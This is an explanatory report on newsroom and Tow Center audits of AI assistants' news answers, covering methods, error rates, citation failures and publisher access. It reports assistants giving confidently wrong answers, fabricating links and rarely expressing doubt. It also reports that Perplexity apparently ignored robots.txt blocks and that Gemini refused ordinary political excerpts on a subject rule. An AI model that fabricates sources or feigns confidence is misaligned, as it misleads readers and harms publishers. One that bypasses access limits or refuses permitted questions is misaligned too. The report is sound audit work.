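# Independent newsroom audits of AI assistants' answers about the news

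## How AI assistants answer news questions and who has tested them

AI assistants are chatbots that search the web and write an answer with sources attached. The best-known are Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Many people now ask them about current events and get a written answer instead of a search engine's list of pages. When public broadcasters in Finland and the Netherlands asked these assistants "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis.

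All three answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. ChatGPT's answer, in Swedish, had two links. One led to the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. That article does not mention Francis's election. Gemini's answer had no links and advised the reader to look on the website of NOS, the Dutch broadcaster. Copilot's answer named Francis as the current pope and, a line later, gave the date of his death.

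In this report, an audit is a test of a released product by people outside the company that makes it (the vendor). Since 2024, three organisations have published audits of how assistants handle news, with poor results. In the largest, journalists found at least one fault serious enough to mislead a reader in 45% of the answers. In another set of tests, the assistants misidentified news articles more than half the time. These error rates are higher than the vendors' own accuracy figures would suggest. Some of the gap may come from differences in what auditors and vendors count as an error, and some from differences in what they can observe, which depends on how an assistant produces an answer.

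### From question to answer

The general design of these products, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, is publicly known, although the products differ and vendors do not publish their full workings. The pope question can illustrate each step of the design.

The question goes first to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. The model either answers from what it learned in training or writes a search query. The choice matters for this question because training text that ended before April 2025 would describe Francis as the living pope in a vast number of documents and contain nothing about Leo XIV as his successor, so an answer without a search will almost certainly be wrong. Gemini's lack of links is consistent with answering without a search but doesn't prove it, since an assistant can also search and then show no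 sources. When NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini's answer included a remark that so widely known a fact needed no link to a recent article. A badly chosen query can also lead to errors. Searching for "pope" alone will bring up biographies and encyclopedia entries, while "pope May 2025" would bring up news.

A search engine then looks up the query in an index, a stored record of pages fetched by automated programs called crawlers, and returns a list of candidate pages. Some assistants also fetch pages on the spot. When this step fails, it is usually because an article is missing: the publisher has blocked the crawler, the article is too new for the index, or it is behind a paywall. The assistant writes its answer from the pages that remain, and the reader seldom learns that anything was missing. Sometimes the answer misstates what is missing. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP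 asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, the reply stated that RTP had no information on the subject, although RTP had published articles about it.

The software has to pick passages from the candidate pages. Pages are long and processing text costs money, so a typical system cuts them into pieces and ranks the pieces by how closely they match the query. A piece can match closely and still be out of date. A sentence from 2019 that calls Francis the head of the Roman Catholic Church matches the pope question about as well as any sentence could, and by late May 2025 the web held twelve years of such sentences and only a few weeks of pages about Leo. Outsiders can't tell whether this is what misled ChatGPT. In other cases the outdated source is visible. Copilot's answer to a BBC question about bird flu mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford, and the source was a BBC article from 2006.

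The model now receives the question and the chosen passages together and writes the answer. The passages make some wordings likelier, but nothing forces the answer to stay with them. Grounding is the extent to which the documents support the statements in an answer. Copilot's answer about the pope is the most telling of the three because it included the date of Francis's death, 21 April 2025, and cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on him. The system had evidently found the fact it needed, but the sentence above was still wrong, so a better search engine would not have helped. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT found a similar fault in a Gemini answer that listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods subject to Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The White House page cited in the answer describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

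The last step is adding the sources. In some designs, the software takes addresses from the list of retrieved pages, so a link leads to a real page, though perhaps the wrong one. ChatGPT's link to the article on Yle may be an error of this sort. In other designs, the model writes the address itself and can produce a fabricated link, which looks like a news link but leads nowhere. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, received fabricated links from three of the four assistants. Some of the fabricated links in the EBU's study pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and NRK worried that on polarising topics a reader who followed one might conclude that NRK had quietly taken an article down.

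An auditor sees only the finished answer and has to guess how the assistant produced it. ChatGPT's mistake about the pope could have happened because it didn't search, because the passages it retrieved were old, or because its answer didn't follow accurate passages. Each problem needs a different fix, and the vendor can check its logs for the cause.

### What publishers let the assistants read

Publishers have some control over whether an assistant can find their pages. A website can keep a plain text file called robots.txt at a standard address, which lists crawlers by name with the parts of the site each may fetch. A vendor may run one crawler to collect training text and another for search, so a publisher can in principle refuse the first and allow the second. Compliance is voluntary, so a crawler can ignore the file and fetch the page anyway unless the publisher also blocks it at the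 server.

Many of the broadcasters in the EBU's study normally use technical measures to block AI assistants. They lifted these blocks while they collected answers and restored them afterwards. The assistants therefore had better access than usual to these broadcasters' articles, and some faults caused by missing pages may be rarer in the study's data than in everyday use.

Syndication also limits blocking. Portals such as Yahoo News and MSN republish many articles with the original publisher's permission. A publisher's robots.txt applies only to its own site, so an assistant may find an article on a portal that it could not fetch from the source. Its answer may then be accurate but direct readers to the portal and credit it instead of the publisher. Corrections to the original may also not reach every copy.

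Under a licensing deal, the vendor pays the publisher, or offers something else of value, for permission to use its articles. OpenAI has such agreements with the Associated Press and the Financial Times, among others. A deal may cover training, display in answers, or both, and the terms are mostly confidential. Permission to use an article does not directly affect whether the model will summarise it faithfully or attach the right link.

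CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, is among a group of media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions and found that 58% were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests that the lawsuit may explain this, but OpenAI has not said how the sources were chosen. If the EBU is right, the lawsuit affected what ChatGPT's Canadian users read about the news without their realising it.

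### The auditors and their interests

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism is a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school in New York. It has no news business to protect, but it is part of a school that trains journalists, and its tests start from a publisher's concern. They check whether an assistant, given a passage from a news article, can name the article and link to its original publisher.

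The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has a more direct stake because assistants draw on its articles and cite it as the source of their statements, and readers may blame it for mistakes it did not make. In a BBC survey published alongside the EBU's study, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors.

The EBU has 113 member organisations in 56 countries, including the BBC, and speaks for them in talks with technology companies. It uses the 2025 study to argue for what its members want, including citations with prominent links to the original and more control over whether and how assistants use their content. It also wants regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' news in assistants. The BBC and the EBU led the study together, using a method the BBC had developed, so their two sets of results do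 not independently confirm each other the way a Tow Center result would.

The newsrooms' stake in the results matters little for questions of fact, since anybody can check who was pope on 28 May 2025. It matters more when the grade is a judgement, such as whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context, or when journalists grade the treatment of their own employer's work. As precautions, the EBU's organisers hid from the journalists which assistant had written which answer, and project teams reviewed every fault that a journalist had marked as significant. The vendors have at least as large a stake in the figures they publish.

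The three organisations have produced four main studies between them.

| Study | Date of test | Products | Task | Answers judged | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, first test | Published November 2024 | ChatGPT's search function | Identify the source of a quotation from a news article | 200 | Tow Center researchers |
| BBC | December 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro, Gemini (standard), Perplexity Pro | Answer a question about the news, using BBC sources where possible | 362 | BBC journalists |
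| Tow Center, second test | Published March 2025 | Eight assistants, free and paid | Identify an article, its publisher and its address from an excerpt | 1,600 | Tow Center researchers |
| EBU and BBC | 24 May to 10 June 2025 | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Answer a question about the news, using the broadcaster's own sources where possible | 2,709 to shared questions, 353 to local ones | 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters |

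The EBU's 2,709 answers come from only 30 different questions. Twenty-three teams put each question to four assistants, which makes 2,760 possible answers, and the organisers then left out refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was free to grade. The sample is broad in languages (14) and countries (18) but covers a narrow range of news. The Tow Center's tasks differ in kind from the broadcasters'. Identifying an article has one right answer, which the researchers know beforehand, whereas someone has to judge the reply to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", another of the EBU's questions. All the answers date from before mid-June 2025, and the vendors have since replaced or updated most of the products.

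### How many people rely on the answers

Only a minority of people use AI assistants for news, but the share is growing. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford University, surveys news audiences across the world every year. Its Digital News Report 2026 put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% the year before, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The figure was 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest group. Only 1% of respondents called chatbots their main source of news. Across the 45 markets surveyed, the most common news use was asking follow-up questions, at 42%, while checking how reliable a news source was came to 33%. A wrong answer about reliability could turn a reader away from an accurate publisher.

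Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of people who don't use them for news. These figures don't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

In a survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not get news from chatbots, so the share among chatbot users must be higher, perhaps much higher. Chatbot users who do click through are also more likely than users of search engines or social media to be verifying a fact or looking into the source. Still, if most readers never follow a wrong link, the harm it does can go unnoticed.

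Far more people use AI to look up information in general than to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a separate survey in nine countries, including Britain and the United States. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reported that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. The size of the rise is approximate because the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered only six countries. People also come across AI news summaries without asking for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

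Checking an answer can take readers a lot of work, even when it links to its sources. Journalists in the EBU's study, who check facts professionally and had written guidance, reported that evaluating a single answer could take several hours.

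## The Tow Center tests of whether assistants can identify a news article

In both of the Tow Center's tests, researchers gave an assistant a passage from a news article, asked where the passage came from and graded the reply against the known answer. The first test, published in November 2024, covered only ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI had just launched it, claiming to have "collaborated extensively with the news industry".

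*How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), published in Columbia Journalism Review, a partner of the Tow Center, tested whether ChatGPT could identify the source articles of 200 quotations. The researchers took one quotation from each of ten articles from 20 publishers. Some publishers had licensing deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and the rest had no tie to the company and either allowed or blocked its search crawler. The researchers used only quotations for which Google or Bing listed the source article among the first three results. A fully correct answer had to give the right publisher, date and web address.

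Of ChatGPT's 200 answers, 153 were partly or entirely wrong. ChatGPT expressed doubt in only seven answers, for example by using the word "might" or saying it couldn't locate the article. In one wrong answer, it credited a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, to a *Time* magazine article published ten days before the letter. The *Time* article was about what Donald Trump's election win meant for LGBTQ+ rights. More than a third of the answers contained a wrong citation of this kind.

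Blocked crawlers explain only a small part of ChatGPT's errors. Forty of the 200 quotations came from publishers that had blocked its search crawler. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it still got 113 of the other 160 wrong, or 71%.

OpenAI called the study "an atypical test of our product" and said that misattribution was hard to address because the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology. Columbia Journalism Review replied that the Tow Center had described its methods and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. The data are now public, which largely resolves the complaint about withholding.

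The second complaint is partly right, since few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find out who published it. The researchers said they chose this design because it let them check systematically whether ChatGPT could reach publishers' articles and cite them accurately. A task with one right answer suits that purpose better than a typical task. A sample of real users' questions would have been more typical, but only OpenAI has those questions, and someone would have had to judge every reply. The design can't show how often an ordinary user receives a wrong source. The Tow Center acknowledged this when it wrote that finding the true frequency of errors would take more rigorous experiments.

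### Eight products and six labels

The Tow Center ran a larger version of the test in February 2025 and published the results the following month in *Columbia Journalism Review* as "AI Search Has a Citation Problem." It tested the search functions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, Gemini, xAI's Grok 2, and a trial version of Grok 3. The results apply to these products as they were in early 2025, not to later versions.

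The researchers again used 20 publishers, this time choosing them for their differing stances on AI. Some allowed the assistants' crawlers and some blocked them, and some had deals with the vendors while others were suing them. The researchers drew ten articles at random from each publisher and picked an excerpt from each by hand, using only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. They gave all 200 excerpts to each of eight products, for a total of 1,600 queries.

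The prompt, reproduced in the techbetter newsletter's *AI search engines are mostly wrong*, asked for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address. The researchers graded each reply by hand only on whether it identified the right article, publisher and web address. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) described the date as a fourth graded point, but the Tow Center's own account leaves it out, so a wrong date should not have lowered an assistant's score.

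Each reply received one of six labels.

| Label | When the researchers used it | Counted as wrong in the overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Article, publisher and address all right | No |
| Correct but incomplete | Some of the three right, the rest missing | No |
| Partially incorrect | Some right, others wrong | Yes |
| Completely incorrect | All three wrong or missing | Yes |
| Not provided | The reply gave no information | No |
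| Crawler blocked | The publisher's robots.txt shuts out the assistant's crawler | Unclear |

The label "Crawler blocked" describes the publisher's settings, while the other five describe the reply. The Tow Center reported correct answers about publishers that had blocked the crawler, so it must have graded at least some of those replies too, but it doesn't explain in the article how this label combines with the others.

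The scheme also counts large and small failures equally in the total. A reply that named the right article and publisher but gave a dead link counted as wrong, just like one that got all three points wrong.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Across the eight products, more than 60% of the replies were wrong. Perplexity's free version had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. The overall figure weights each product equally, regardless of how many people used it, and Perplexity and xAI each had two products in the test. Grok 3 gave 188 of the wrong replies, close to a fifth. Without it, the overall error rate would fall to the mid-fifties.

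ChatGPT gave a wrong answer for 134 of the 200 excerpts. It never declined to answer, and it signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 replies. According to the technology site TechSpot, 28% of its replies were completely correct and 57% completely incorrect. That leaves about 20 that were partly wrong and about 10 that were correct but incomplete.

The second test's total of 134 can't safely be compared with the first test's 153, because the researchers counted the publication date towards accuracy only in the first test. The same replies could therefore have scored better in the second. OpenAI may also have improved the product in the three months between the tests.

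Copilot's results depend heavily on how one treats refusals. It declined 104 of its 200 queries, more than any other product. TechSpot reported that 16 of the other 96 replies were completely correct, 14 partially correct and 66 completely incorrect, and concluded that Copilot was "roughly 70 percent inaccurate". That figure counts only the queries Copilot answered. The completely incorrect replies were 33% of all 200 queries, the measure that gives ChatGPT its 67%. If the partially correct replies also contained errors, the figures rise to 83% of answered queries and 40% of all queries. Copilot was therefore about as error-prone as the best product in the test when all queries are counted, but worse than ChatGPT when only answered queries are. It was not very useful by either measure, since it fully identified only about one article in twelve.

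When an assistant couldn't identify an excerpt, for instance because the publisher had blocked it, the Tow Center expected it to decline or express doubt. Copilot was the only product that declined more often than it answered, and every other product was more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge a limit. Gemini refused some excerpts that seemed to be about politics, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. It told the user that it couldn't help with elections and political figures "right now" and suggested a Google search. These refusals followed a rule about subject matter, so they aren't evidence that Gemini could detect when it lacked an answer.

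Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, were the two paid products tested alongside free versions. Both gave more right answers than their free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. Suppose, hypothetically, that a free version answers 120 of 200 queries and gets 80 right, while a paid version answers 180 and gets 100 right. The paid version identifies 20 more articles but also gives 40 more wrong answers.

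Whether the paid version of an assistant is worth paying for depends on whether the user checks its answers. Somebody who opens every link will discard most of the bad answers and benefit from the extra attempts, but somebody who doesn't check would do better with the version that more often leaves a question unanswered. The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution* reported that the paid services performed worse. They did make more errors, but they also found more of the articles.

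Two pairs of products are also weak evidence about paid assistants in general. Grok 2 and Grok 3 were different generations of model, so they differed in more than price.

### Wrong sources and dead links

An assistant can fail this test by naming the wrong article or by giving the wrong URL for the right one, and some products were much more prone to one error than the other. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3's main problem was bad URLs, with 154 citations in its 200 replies leading to error pages. More than half of Gemini's replies also contained a fabricated or broken link, but the other products made this error far less often. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page instead of the article.

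An error page doesn't prove that the assistant made up the address, because publishers move and delete pages. In this test, however, Google had listed every source article, so each had a working address. It is therefore hard to blame the publisher for a dead link to the right article, though the publisher might have moved or deleted a different article that the assistant linked to.

A reply with a dead link cannot be fully correct, so if each of Grok 3's 154 dead links came from a different reply, they alone were enough to account for most of the 188 failures behind its 94% failure rate. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok often attached a fabricated link even when it had identified the right article. A reader could recover from that mistake by searching for the headline. DeepSeek's misattributions are harder to recover from because they send the reader to the wrong article or publisher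 from the start.

### Publishers that blocked the crawlers

Whether a publisher allowed an assistant's crawler was a poor guide to whether the assistant would identify the publisher's articles correctly or decline to answer. The Tow Center could check this for five of the eight products, because OpenAI, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google had made their crawlers' names public, while DeepSeek and xAI had not.

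Copilot had the best access to publishers' sites but the most refusals. None of the 20 publishers had blocked its crawler, Bingbot, which also serves Microsoft's Bing search engine, so blocking it would remove a publisher from Bing's results. Google lets publishers block Gemini separately, through Google-Extended, without affecting their place in its search results. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini access, but it gave only one completely correct reply. Similarly, in the first test, *Mother Jones* and the *Washington Post* both allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT rarely identified quotations from either.

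Some of these failures may have occurred because publishers blocked crawlers in ways the researchers couldn't see. The researchers checked each publisher's robots.txt file, but publishers can also block crawlers through services from companies such as Cloudflare and TollBit, which don't show up in that file. Blocking can't explain every failure, since Copilot shares a crawler with Bing, and publishers want to appear in Bing's search results.

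Correct answers about publishers that had blocked the assistants' crawlers drew more attention. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles that it should not have been able to read. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which had blocked Perplexity's crawlers, kept the articles behind a paywall and had no formal relationship with the company. Perplexity has claimed it "respects robots.txt directives". Neither company answered the Tow Center's requests for comment.

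The Tow Center concluded that Perplexity may have disregarded *National Geographic*'s instructions. It did not claim to have proved this, because an assistant can identify a passage without fetching the original page. Another site may have republished the article, with or without permission, or a news story or blog post may have quoted the passage and named its source. In principle, the text may also have been in the model's training data, collected before the publisher blocked access, or the assistant may have used another company's search index.

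Perplexity could have identified an occasional paywalled article from a copy, a quotation or a stored version elsewhere. Its success with all ten from *National Geographic* is harder to explain this way, because every article would have needed such a source. In 2024 the developer Robb Knight and the magazine *Wired* had already reported signs that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. *National Geographic*'s server logs could show whether Perplexity had crawled the articles, unless the crawler had disguised itself.

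Columbia Journalism Review also cited a report by the trade publication *Press Gazette* that the *New York Times* received 146,000 visits from Perplexity in January 2025, more than any other news site, although the *Times* blocked Perplexity's crawler. This is weaker evidence, because an assistant can link to a page using the headline and address in a search listing without having read it.

Microsoft replied to the Tow Center that it respects robots.txt and honours the wishes of websites that don't want their content used with its generative models. The test doesn't show whether that is true, because no publisher in it had blocked Copilot's crawler.

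### Copies of articles

The researchers could directly observe only one route to blocked text, which was through copies on other websites. The *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, had blocked all of the company's crawlers. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a quotation from a *Times* feature about an endangered whale species, it cited a website called DMS Retail, which had published the whole article without credit. ChatGPT also cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

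In both cases OpenAI may have fully complied with the publisher's robots.txt. The publisher still lost control of the article, and a reader who followed the link would have gone to another company's site. *USA Today* could avoid this by ending syndication or setting conditions for its portals, but the *Times* had neither option because the other site had copied its article without permission.

Assistants also cited copies of articles from publishers that wanted to appear in their answers. *MIT Technology Review* allowed OpenAI's crawler, but ChatGPT credited one of the magazine's articles to *Government Technology*, which had republished it. The *Texas Tribune* was a Perplexity partner, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. Mat Honan, the editor in chief of *MIT Technology Review*, told Columbia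 Journalism Review that he had seen several assistants cite a rewritten version of a story instead of the original reporting, and that publishers had little recourse.

The prompt asked for the original publisher, so an assistant that names Yahoo News is wrong. But a reader who follows the link finds the same text, so the error harms the publisher rather than the reader. Harm to publishers was the Tow Center's main concern. Citing a plagiarist is worse, because the reader cannot be sure the copy is accurate.

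### Licensing deals

The Tow Center found that accuracy varied widely among publishers that had partnered with AI companies. A licensing deal might be expected to prevent most of these failures, because it often includes a direct feed of the publisher's articles, so the assistant doesn't need to crawl the website. By February 2025 OpenAI had signed its seventeenth such deal, and Perplexity had set up a programme to share revenue with publishers.

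*Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the most accurately identified publishers in the test, but neither ChatGPT nor either version of Perplexity identified all ten of its excerpts. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, is also an OpenAI partner, allowed OpenAI's search crawler. ChatGPT identified one of its ten excerpts and gave no web address for it. In the first test, ChatGPT had often misidentified quotations from the *New York Post* and *The Atlantic*, although both had deals with OpenAI and allowed all of its crawlers. Futurism noted that ChatGPT also often gave entirely inaccurate answers about *Politico*, whose owner, Axel Springer, had praised its partnership with OpenAI the month before.

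These cases show that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation, but they don't establish that deals make no difference. Ten excerpts per publisher is a very small sample, so one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to more than 40%. Publishers with deals also differ from those without in size, fame and how widely other sites copy their articles, so even a clear difference between the two groups would be hard to attribute to the deals.

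A deal might also not help because the contract promises features that the vendor has not yet built. In mid-2024, Nieman Lab found ChatGPT giving broken links to the websites of OpenAI's news partners. OpenAI answered that the citation features in its licensing contracts had not launched. ChatGPT's search function launched some months later. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of *Time*, told the Tow Center that the AI companies intended to present partners' articles accurately but had not committed to being right every time.

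The Tow Center tests checked whether assistants cited articles accurately. They can't show whether assistants cite some publishers more often because of business deals, since every query had a particular article as its answer. A reporter for the journalism institute Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT's new search function for news about three Florida cities and found that most of the links went to outlets whose owners had deals with OpenAI. The state's largest newspapers did not appear in the results. OpenAI had said that partners would not automatically get higher priority, and a handful of searches by one person isn't enough to show that they did.

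The Tow Center asked all six vendors in the second test for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI sent nearly the same statement as in November. It said it helped 400 million weekly users find quality content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", had worked with partners on the accuracy of citations, and let publishers manage their appearance in search through robots.txt. The passage that Columbia Journalism Review printed did not include OpenAI's earlier description of the test as atypical. Nolan (2025), who covered the study for *Fortune* in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, also asked OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI for comment. She contacted them outside American working hours, and none replied immediately.

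### What the 60% measures

Many press accounts reported the result as a general error rate. GovTech's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* gave the answer as "Sixty percent of the time." Nolan wrote that the assistants were confidently wrong over 60% of the time, but that figure also includes wrong replies that expressed doubt.

The figure is narrower than either description. It is the share of 1,600 queries, each run once in February 2025, in which an assistant gave the wrong article, publisher or URL for an excerpt that Google could trace to its source. It does not measure how accurately the assistants report the news, because the test did not ask them to report any.

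The Tow Center's test also does not measure the share of citations that are wrong in ordinary answers. When an assistant answers an ordinary question from pages it has retrieved, the software already has their addresses. In the Tow Center's task, the assistant is given the text and must find the page. A search engine does this easily because it can match the exact words. An assistant writes its own query, and if that query describes the subject instead of repeating the wording, the results may be other articles on the same subject. This would explain why so many replies named a real but different article, though only the vendors can see what the assistants searched for. The tendency to invent an address instead of leaving it out is more likely to carry over to ordinary answers than the tendency to name the wrong article.

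The researchers used only excerpts that Google could match to the original article, so an assistant's failure can't be blamed on an obscure article or a passage too common to trace. But this selection also meant that Google's success rate was always going to be 100%, so the test can't show how much better a search engine is than an assistant at matching news excerpts to their articles in general.

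The researchers ran each query once and warned that a second run would probably produce different replies. In the first test, they had asked ChatGPT twice about a quotation from the *Washington Post*. The first time, ChatGPT credited the *New York Times*, gave a wrong date and included no link. The second time, its answer was entirely correct and linked to the article. The Tow Center thought the likely cause was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

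A later Tow Center article, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), pointed to another source of variation, the automated routing that decides whether to search the web. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told *Wired* that the capture had not happened. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. More coverage was available by then, so the two answers are not directly comparable, but the wrong answer is what one would expect from a model that relied on its training.

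Running each query only once affects the totals less than the detailed results. If the 200 excerpts were independent, chance alone would move ChatGPT's 67% by about seven percentage points in either direction, which is too little to turn a bad result into a good one. Results for one product and one publisher are based on ten replies and could be quite different on another day. The Tow Center said its findings should not be extended to all models or news organisations.

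In February 2026, a test with a different task produced very different scores. Researchers put 2,100 same-day news questions to six commercial chatbots, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that many of them scored above 90% when they could choose from a list of possible answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, 2026) found that this accuracy depended almost entirely on retrieval. The chatbots were a year newer than those in the Tow Center test, so the difference in scores can't all be due to the task. But to pick the right answer about an event from a short list, an assistant only has to find some page that reports it, whereas the Tow Center's question had a single article as its answer.

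## Answers graded by journalists in the BBC and European Broadcasting Union studies

The BBC tested how well the assistants report the news, which the Tow Center's tests did not cover. In December 2024 it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about current events and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC usually blocks these assistants, but Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that it had changed its robots.txt file to give them access for the test. BBC journalists who specialised in the subjects then graded the answers. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) lists seven criteria they used, including accuracy, impartiality, context and the treatment of BBC content.

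The BBC published the results in February 2025. Its journalists found a significant issue in 51% of the 362 answers they graded, and at least a minor one in 91%. Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues, at more than 60%, and Perplexity the lowest, at just above 40%. Among the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced a factual error, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

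Press accounts also reported that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in those articles. Tobitt reported eight faulty quotations and 62 answers that quoted the BBC, so the 13% is the number of faulty quotations divided by the number of answers. If many of those answers had more than one quotation, the share of faulty quotations was lower. The sample is also small, so even as a share of answers, eight out of 62 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 23%.

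The study covered one publisher and one language, and the publisher graded the answers itself. In March 2025 a BBC interviewee told the EBU (2025) that the BBC would repeat the study, preferably with other newsrooms. The interviewee wanted to know whether newsrooms working in smaller languages would find the same problems or more.

### Thirty questions in fourteen languages

In the repeat study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries all asked the same 30 "core" questions. The organisers started from a long list of the BBC audience's most common search questions and added data from the EBU. They kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. They did not consider how difficult the questions were or try to trick the assistants. The questions included "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "Why did Justin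 Trudeau resign?"

Four broadcasters asked the questions in English and the other 18 translated them. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so there are 23 sets of answers. Some broadcasters also added questions about local and national stories. The journalists graded 353 answers to these, but the EBU leaves them out of its main figures because each broadcaster chose its own questions.

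The test was probably easier than everyday use. All the broadcasters had to agree on the questions in advance, so few questions concerned stories that were still developing when the assistants answered, and the EBU notes that assistants are known to struggle with such stories. The organisers had also checked that the broadcasters had relevant articles, and the broadcasters had lifted their blocks on the assistants.

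The broadcasters used the free versions of the four assistants with their default settings, to reproduce what most people see. The BBC had earlier tested paid versions of all but Gemini. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash. The organisers considered including AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, but left them out because Google often showed none for news questions.

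Each question went into a new chat. It began with an instruction, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see what assistants did with their articles. Of the 2,709 answers, 2,221 (82%) used or mentioned the broadcaster's content. Journalists did not mark an answer down for using other publishers instead.

### How the journalists graded an answer

The 271 journalists graded about eleven answers each, on average, including the answers to local questions. They gave an answer up to six ratings:

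- **Accuracy:** whether the facts were right.
- **Quotations:** whether any direct quotations matched the cited source and named the right speaker.
- **Sourcing:** whether the cited sources supported the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the reader could tell one from the other, and whose opinion it was.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant had added opinions that a reader might take for the broadcaster's.
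- **Context:** whether a non-expert had enough information and enough points of view to understand the answer.

For each criterion, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". Issues counted as "significant" rather than "some" if they had a material effect. An accuracy error, for example, was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Journalists had to describe every significant fault in writing. They also had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later events would not make a correct answer look wrong.

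Under an additional rule for the sourcing rating, any answer without a link to a specific page counted as having a significant issue. A correct reply to "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" therefore went into the 45% if it had no link, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were wrong. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a reader can't check an answer that gives no source.

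The organisers gave the journalists written and video instructions, with examples of "some" and "significant" faults for each rating. A project team at each broadcaster then reviewed every significant fault to check that the journalist had given clear evidence and put it in the right category. The team compared similar cases and went back to the journalist where necessary. A central team from the BBC and the EBU then checked the data again.

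This review was much better at removing unjustified complaints than at finding missed errors. The EBU says that reviewers checked the faults journalists had marked as significant, and whether sourcing problems had been logged correctly, but it does not mention anyone rereading the answers that journalists had passed as accurate. Some answers took hours to check, so the journalists probably missed some errors, which would make the published rates too low.

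### Results by assistant

The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, followed by accuracy and context. The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. Most of the figures for individual assistants were calculated from the counts in the EBU's appendix.

| Significant issue with | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
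|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |
| Accuracy, without quotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Quotations (only answers that had any) | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
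| Editorialisation (only answers that used the broadcaster's content) | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Number of answers | 2,709 | 678 | 675 | 675 | 681 |

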